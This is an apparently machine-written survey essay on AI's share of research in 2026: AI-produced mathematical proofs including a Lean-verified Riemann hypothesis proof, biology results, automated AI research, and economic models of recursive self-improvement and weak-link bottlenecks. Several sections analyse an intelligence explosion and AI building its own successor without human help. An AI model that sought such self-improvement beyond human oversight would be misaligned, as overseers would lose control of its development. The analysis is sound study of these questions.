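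The best-known manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The zeta function is a function of complex numbers, and its zeros contain information about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker result, that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

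Number theorists worked through this proof in detail. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), they had expected a proof to need new concepts, but the model found hidden connections between old ones. It relied in part on techniques developed by Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn. Human mathematicians also build on one another's techniques, so the result is no less a discovery. But people did contribute to the manuscripts. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton (2026) notes that OpenAI departed from its standard procedure for the work on the zeta function, and that someone edited one version, with a weaker bound of 11/12, to make it readable. In October Dunn said he believed that version was correct.

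It is unclear whether people chose all the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to choose research questions, the part of research that people have been least willing to hand over.

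Mathematicians disagreed about whether to welcome the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said it marked the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. The Association for Human Mathematics said that publishing over 700 files at once demonstrated power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Before the release, more than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. These critics object that mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and that large numbers of unreadable proofs do little to help them. Few of them deny that AI can prove theorems.

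### Disputes over credit

It is also hard to tell who proposed an answer when AI works on a problem that people are close to solving. In September 2026 OpenAI said its model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), such suspicions could make researchers afraid to use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

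In August OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each advance solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. One of them, on a question about infinite groups, built on two recent papers by people. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that those papers show people were not stuck on the question. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in their paper, but that the company had not done so in its publicity. Publicity can therefore make AI's share of a discovery look larger than the paper does.

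### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop Lean and its mathematical library, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

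*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. No other AI result described here has had such strong outside confirmation. The proof also implies OpenAI's weaker claim that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, because it shows that the zeros in question have real part 1/2. It does not show that OpenAI's own argument is sound.

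thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces parts of Alpöge's own account, the only one we have of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where the same method might work for the hypothesis. Claude then suggested a key feature of the construction and, Alpöge says, "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he published the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. So a person chose the question and helped answer it, but Claude seems to have done most of the work.

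The proof has been harder to understand than to verify. Rubinstein, with the help of three AI systems, has written a 265-page guide, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Another team has reduced the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. The Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and he noted that nobody fully understands it yet, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute will award its million-dollar prize for a solution only after publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

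People may not have been far behind. Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the hypothesis, more than 900 pages long and written without AI, became public on the same day. Masullo says it is incomplete. If he or others can fill its gaps, Claude will have brought the proof forward by perhaps a few years, and it would be wrong to say the problem was beyond people.

### How much of mathematics?

These are exceptional results. Epoch AI's *AI in math* covers the less famous work that makes up most of mathematics. In August 2026, authors acknowledged using AI in 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review), up from 4 per cent in April. Authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution in 6 per cent of the August preprints.

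These figures depend on what authors disclose. Some may hide their use of AI, and part of the rise may come from authors becoming more likely to mention it. But even if the true share of papers with a substantial AI contribution were three times the reported share, more than four papers in five would still lack one. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts do not change the share much, since mathematicians post several thousand papers a month. Weighted by importance, they may count for far more, but nobody has a measure of importance that would let us calculate how much of the year's mathematics AI did.

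### Natural science

In natural science, somebody usually has to test an answer on physical material. *The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies* (*Nature*, 2025), by Kyle Swanson and colleagues, shows how AI can fit into such work. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments. The researchers asked a group of AI agents to design some that would bind to recent variants of the coronavirus. The agents were built on a language model and had roles such as immunologist and critic. They decided to modify four existing nanobodies, and produced 92 designs using a series of existing programs for predicting protein structures and binding.

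Human biologists then made and tested the nanobodies. More than 90 per cent could be produced in soluble form, and two bound better to recent variants. People chose the question and did the laboratory work, while AI proposed the answers and did most of the design. The tests are good evidence that some of the designs work in the laboratory, though a nanobody that binds to a virus is far from being a medicine. The study had no human team doing the same task, so we can't tell whether the agents did better than people would have or only saved them time.

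Claude's role in a more recent case is disputed. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had announced a discovery in biology (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, people chose the question and Claude may have helped, but it did not make the discovery alone. Someone independent would have to compare what the group told Claude with Claude's replies to find out how much it added.

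### AI research

The highest estimates of AI's share of research come from AI companies describing their own work. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 index of research automation that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might overrate work by a similar model. Outsiders can't check the figure without access to the company's internal records.

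In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements and says that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) also reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

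*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a more demanding test by independent researchers. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

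Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and authors may be hard on work that departs from their own. The models were also older than the ones behind that autumn's results in mathematics. Still, the judges knew the questions better than anyone and had no product to sell. Their verdict conflicts less with the companies' claims than it seems to, because OpenAI claims success on tasks that someone has already defined, whereas Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to decide what would count as a good answer to an open question. Agents can evidently do much of the engineering in AI research, but this does not show that they can produce research that experts accept, or that AI development has become faster.

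### Where AI does most of the work

This is how the main cases divide up:

| Case | Chose the question | Proposed the answer | Carried out the work | Judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős set | People | AI | AI | Lean |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | People, perhaps partly AI | AI | AI | Lean for about 42%, people for the rest |
| Riemann hypothesis | A person | A person and AI | Mostly AI | Lean; people are still studying it |
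| Nanobodies | People | AI | AI on the computer, people in the laboratory | People, by experiment |
| Enzyme system | People, by the Copenhagen group's account | Disputed | People for four years, then disputed | Disputed |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | AI | AI | People, who rejected it |

AI has gone furthest where a computer can check the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that "you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability hardly extends beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Nothing rules out an AI that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding, though that would be strange.

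The cases so far fit the narrower view somewhat better. Biologists can test a nanobody, but each test takes laboratory work, so a model cannot try thousands of candidates in an afternoon as it can with a proof. No program can check whether an AI paper's question is well framed. But forecasts based on what AI can't do yet have held up poorly. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

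AI now does most of the work on some precisely stated mathematical problems when companies apply their strongest models to them. It is not yet the main driver of mathematics as a whole, at least by number of papers, but its share is growing quickly. In AI research, it may do most of the engineering on some well-defined tasks, but people still lead most of the research, even by Anthropic's own count. In the natural sciences, AI proposes ideas and analyses results, but people still do most of the work.

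## Would AI research done by AI speed itself up?

AI research done by AI could speed itself up, because a better way of training AI can produce a system that is better at finding ways to train AI. In most other sciences, a discovery made by AI does not make the AI a better researcher. The new nanobodies, for example, did not improve the agents that designed them. Self-improvement of this kind is the modern form of Good's intelligence explosion, and it could turn AI from an assistant into the main driver of progress, meaning that AI would do most of the work and set the pace.

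The loop could also fade out, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than their problems get harder.

### The simplest model

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a system to a given level falls. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years.

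Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does each month is proportional to efficiency, because algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same computers do twice as much research.

For efficiency to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but AI now does research twice as fast. So each doubling takes

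2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | no limit |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | about 110 months |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 41 months |

Progress slows down when *r* is below 1, even though AI keeps improving, and accelerates when *r* is above 1, where any number of doublings would fit into a limited time. The 41 months mean that progress would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it; like Roodman's date for infinite output, they are not a forecast. The model leaves out the computing power and time that experiments need, and the physical limits on how efficient an algorithm can be.

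*r* can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling. In the idea production function, *r* is roughly 1/*β*, so the estimates by Bloom and colleagues give an *r* of about 0.3 for the US economy and about 5 for computer chips. Chip research got much harder, but the number of transistors on a chip still doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If chips could have done all that research and built their own factories, progress would have accelerated.

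For AI itself, estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites historical data from three areas of AI research, with central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to 董 in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025) uses a much wider range, from 0.4 to 3.6. The estimates are uncertain partly because computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover. If some of the progress came from more computing power rather than more research, *r* is lower than it looks.

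### The philosophical case and its critics

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers made Good's argument more careful. He distinguished human-level AI from AI+, which exceeds the most intelligent person, and AI++, which is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. If engineers build human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as writing better programs, they can extend it to get AI+. Human reproduction also creates intelligent beings, but it can't be extended in this way, because having more children doesn't lead to greater intelligence.

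Chalmers's argument that AI+ will lead to AI++ relies on the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. Chalmers allows that disasters could interrupt this process, or that people or machines might choose not to continue it. He also expects each stage to follow the last within decades, so his conclusion doesn't require a sudden explosion.

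The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) disputed the proportionality thesis in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He pointed out that a system could improve itself forever without its intelligence ever passing a fixed limit. If the first improvement adds half of the system's original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the system never reaches twice its original intelligence.

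Chalmers had already responded to the objection about diminishing returns by arguing that small differences in ability can make large differences to what someone designs. For example, Turing was perhaps not vastly more intelligent than the average person, but he helped to invent the computer. This is weak evidence, since Turing also had an unusual education and other people's mathematics to build on. But Walsh's example is no stronger, because he chose the rate at which the improvements shrink. In the simple model, *r* already includes diminishing returns, so we have to measure it to know whether they are strong enough to stop the loop.

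Walsh also objected that human intelligence is not a special point on the scale, so we have no reason to expect a sudden change when machines pass it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) partly supports him with a model in which feedback can become self-amplifying at any level of capability. But even if human intelligence is not special in itself, the ability to replace human AI researchers matters to the pace of research, because they are scarce. Chan and colleagues note that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions.

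In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly that defenders of an intelligence explosion need much better evidence than they have offered, because fast growth would have to last through several orders of magnitude to leave people far behind. He expects growth to slow as ideas get harder to find, as part of the process fails to keep up, or as engineers reach physical limits. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

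The same is true of Epoch's Capabilities Index, where each doubling of the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points. But a linear gain on an index can still be a large gain in research. If Epoch multiplied every score by ten, each doubling would add 45 points, but each point would correspond to a tenth as much research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look at the whole loop, from efficiency through capability to research, where the choice of scale cancels out.

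Thorstad's demand for evidence of long-lasting growth is harder to meet, but some who expect the loop to accelerate claim much less than long-lasting growth. Davidson and Houlden estimated that if AI did all AI research, there was about a 60 per cent chance that it would compress three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress ten years into one. At Epoch's recent rate, three years of progress is 42 points, about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A burst of that size would matter a great deal even if growth slowed straight afterwards, and Thorstad's arguments are much weaker against it.

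### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If a company with 1,000 researchers added a million AI researchers but no chips, each researcher would have about a thousandth of the computing power for experiments that each had before. They would have even less in practice, because the AI researchers would run on the same chips.

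How much this matters depends on how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which is below 1 when neither can do much without the other. In their first model it was about 2.6, so extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. Their second model assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. There the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

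In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that software improvements alone could make AI much more capable on existing chips. Better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Most importantly, researchers can test ideas on small models first.

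That last reply works only if what helps small models also helps large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore pay off only when companies keep adding computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

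C = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is the computing power used in training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms don't increase capability until the company buys more chips. The real limit is probably less strict. Researchers may have found mostly methods that suit large models because companies kept buying chips, so there was little reason to look for others.

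### Time around the loop

Training time is a constraint as well as chips. A large model takes three months or more to train, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). In the simple model with *r* = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months and the sixth about two, so from the sixth onwards efficiency would have to double faster than a company could train a new large model.

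The philosopher Toby Ord's analysis centres on this delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can head for infinity on a definite date only if the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. But growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles efficiency, the second triples it, the third quadruples it and so on. Efficiency is then 120 times as high after one year and more than 360,000 times as high after two.

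A minimum training time therefore rules out the mathematical singularity but not very fast growth. Companies can also improve AI without training a new model from scratch, for example by giving it better tools. Or they can use a more efficient method to finish training sooner, though they then give up some of the gain in capability.

### How strong is the loop now?

The simple model assumes that AI does all AI research, which it does not. Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that also applies when people do part of it. Progress accelerates by itself if

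*r* × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

where they measure efficiency on a logarithmic scale. They set *r* at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch's data, they put the last factor at about 6.5. The condition then holds if each additional index point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

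Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual rise in productivity per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, so they conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration".

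They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point over the same 16 points. And engineering is only part of research, so total research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

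The threshold also depends heavily on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If research effort triples each year, these imply:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | *r* | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
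| Pretraining, overall | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even 9 per cent a point would be enough. So the loop is probably still too weak, but that conclusion depends on numbers that outsiders cannot measure well. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish better numbers, such as how much of their research spending goes to people, experiments and running AI researchers.

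Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. If AI improves just one of two necessary training steps, and each accounts for half the cost, making that step free would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues are more concerned with what would happen once AI could do all AI research. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, and that in some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

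The most striking estimate is that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if no obstacles slowed it. In the simple model with a first doubling of 12 months, reaching that speed would take 39 months if *r* is 1.9 and more than eight years if it is 1.2. Reaching it in 18 months would require a first doubling of between two and six months. Algorithmic efficiency that triples each year doubles in about seven and a half months, which is too slow. Millions of new AI researchers might make the first doubling fast enough if there were enough chips for their experiments.

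News reports differ on how confident the authors are. Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, writes that self-improving AI "will create" an intelligence explosion, but later says the authors consider one far from certain. In their own summary, they write only that automating AI research "could lead to" one, and that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* says they call the evidence preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect. According to Exame, they think the explosion has not begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point.

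Chan and colleagues therefore differ in emphasis from Cunningham and colleagues but do not contradict them. Cunningham and colleagues found the loop too weak in 2026, when people still did most of the research, and it could still become strong enough once AI no longer had to wait for people.

### Has AI already sped up AI research?

AI companies use AI much more than they did. According to Stan, AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have been 1 per cent or less at the start. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some specialists at a workshop saw AI's growing role as the beginning of the loop, while others saw the use of ordinary software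 tools.

More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but Epoch's index kept rising by about 14 or 15 points a year. AI may still have helped, since progress might have slowed without it. But if code had been the main limit on progress, the index should have risen much faster.

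Choosing what to try may matter more than writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. This suggests that AI can help with more than engineering, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

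A test by METR had a less impressive result. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. It then let six AI models start from the March 2026 record and spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4 per cent. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder.

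This is a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it may pick many apples on its first day but very few after that, until someone builds a taller robot.

Anthropic's statements seem to conflict. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI building AI has sped up progress since the summer. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, disputes Amodei's claim and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

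Amodei and the system card could both be right, because a loop can speed up progress without being strong enough to sustain itself. With *r* = 1 and a rise of 9 per cent a point, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency leads to about 6 per cent more research effort, which raises efficiency by another 6 per cent. That leads to a further 3.6 per cent, and so on. The gains add up to about 25 per cent and then stop, as in Walsh's example. With the lower productivity figures from METR's survey, the original 10 per cent grows to only 12 to 14 per cent. Progress would then be about 15 to 40 per cent faster than without the loop, well short of double and hard to detect within a few months.

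The pace of progress alone may also mislead us in either direction. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes how feedback can become self-amplifying before the acceleration is visible, and how progress can be fast without self-amplification, for instance because researchers were very productive to begin with. If companies share their improvements, feedback can become self-amplifying across the industry even when it isn't within any single company.

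Forecasts vary partly because they concern different events. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Clark could be right even if progress did not accelerate, because in the simple model progress slows down whenever *r* is below 1, even though AI does all the research.

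### Does replacement need the loop?

AI could take over most of the work of discovery without this loop, as long as people kept improving AI by other means. But they would find it hard to keep up the present pace for long. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. A workforce of 5,000 researchers that tripled every year would exceed 10 million after seven years, about as many researchers as worked in all fields worldwide in 2018 by UNESCO's count. Companies could keep adding chips for somewhat longer, until they ran short of money or electricity.

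Whether AI needs to speed up its own research therefore depends on how much better it still has to become. People and chips could supply a few more years of growth at the present rate, but if decades of growth are needed, AI would have to do a large part of AI research itself. Even then, this feedback loop would not have to be self-sustaining, because a weaker loop still multiplies the effect of people's work.

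A self-sustaining loop matters more for the pace of progress, because AI could then keep accelerating without more people or chips. But it might accelerate only in AI research and similar fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because a computer can check the results quickly. AI might then redesign its own training every few months, while a new medicine still took years to test.

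## How far would the remaining human tasks slow progress?

Even after machines took over most of the work, people could still set the pace of progress if a weak link, such as testing new medicines, still depended on them. Assumption (c) of the replacement argument rules this out.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), is the most detailed attempt to measure how much such weak links matter. It estimates what automation has contributed to American growth since 1950 and simulates what AI might add. Its figures are for productivity and income, which are easier to measure than discovery. Charles Jones also worked on the estimates of falling research productivity. He and Tonetti call version 0.4, from March 2026, preliminary, and they issued another version in May.

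### Tasks that depend on one another

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a fixed set of tasks, such as tilling the soil and planting the seed on a farm. Either a worker or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Automation happens when firms switch a task from a worker to a machine.

How much the remaining human tasks slow progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. σ is high between selling rolls and selling cake, because a café that runs out of rolls can sell more cake, but low between anaesthesia and surgery, because a hospital without an anaesthetist can't make up for it by hiring more surgeons. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output limited by the others. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the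 example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They rely partly on studies of how easily machines replace workers in general, which give elasticities between about 0.3 and 0.7. Those figures include tasks switching from workers to machines, which σ excludes, so σ should be lower.

They also look at how much firms spend on computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it became cheaper. Instead, the share of business income that went to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent. This is good evidence that computing has needed people to do other tasks alongside it, but those computers could not do most of the other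 tasks themselves. A machine that could do them would not depend on people in the same way.

Replacement may also be easier at first than later. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the automation of computer vision, where training a system is a large fixed cost that big firms can spread over more work. It projects that by 2035 automation will reach 23 per cent of firms, which employ 60 per cent of workers. In the model, the elasticity between labour and AI falls over time from above 1 to below 1. This elasticity differs from σ, which compares one task with another. If the model is right, early success at replacing people is a poor guide to how easily AI could replace the rest.

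### What unlimited output would add

Suppose AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while all the other tasks stayed as they were. Let *M* be the output of the tasks AI takes over, *H* the output of the rest and *Y* total output. If we write *ρ* for (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1, and choose suitable units, the model is:

Y^(−*ρ*) = M^(−*ρ*) + H^(−*ρ*)

In a competitive market, the share of total spending that goes to the first group is *s* = M^(−*ρ*) / Y^(−*ρ*). The rest therefore accounts for H^(−*ρ*) = (1 − *s*) Y^(−*ρ*). As *M* grows without limit, M^(−*ρ*) shrinks to zero, and only the second term is left. The new output Y′ then satisfies Y′^(−*ρ*) = (1 − *s*) Y^(−*ρ*), which gives:

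Y′ / Y = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the gain is 1/(1 − *s*). Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If a program spends a third of its running time on one step, making that step instantaneous makes the program only 1.5 times as fast.

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore raise output by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider everything a person could do remotely with a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of national income, and if half of their work is of this kind, *s* is one third. With σ at 0.3, unlimited output of all these tasks would raise total output by about 19 per cent (the paper prints 18). The result depends heavily on σ:

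| σ | Gain from unlimited software (*s* = 2%) | Gain from unlimited remote work (*s* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

These figures are too low as a forecast, because the calculation holds everything else constant, with the people AI replaces doing no other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally good at them, twice as many people would do those tasks, and the gain from unlimited remote work at σ = 0.3 would be 48 per cent instead of 19.

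The calculation also leaves out new ideas. Unlimited remote workers would include unlimited scientists, at least for the parts of science that need only a computer, and they might find ways to improve the other tasks. But research has weak links too, as the economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). If AI could perform unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up half the cost of research, the same formula gives twice as much research when σ is 0.5, but only 35 per cent more when σ is 0.3. Even a doubling would offset only about 13 years of falling research productivity, at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated.

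### Automation since 1950

The effect of removing weak links one after another is much larger. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti start from the moment a firm automates a task. It switches when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. Productivity growth is therefore:

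baseline growth + (machines' share of income) × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline covers workers getting better at given tasks and anything else that raises productivity. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, total productivity grew 1.2 per cent a year, and machines' share of income averaged 35 per cent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was at most −0.1 per cent a year, which implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. The gap was at least 3 points in every sector they studied, and 9.5 points in computers and electronics.

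The low figure for workers reflects less badly on them than it seems to, because it excludes the benefits of longer schooling, which official statistics count separately, and of better tools, which count as better machines. Jones and Tonetti think that today's graduates would probably not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than those of 1950 if neither had a computer.

They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but the machines they already used had kept improving as fast as they did. Private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth. About a third of tasks were automated by 1950, and 81 per cent by 2023. Progress on the first third alone would soon have stopped making much difference. Productivity is only one part of growth, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), notes on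 a talk by both economists, attributes about half of all economic growth to automation.
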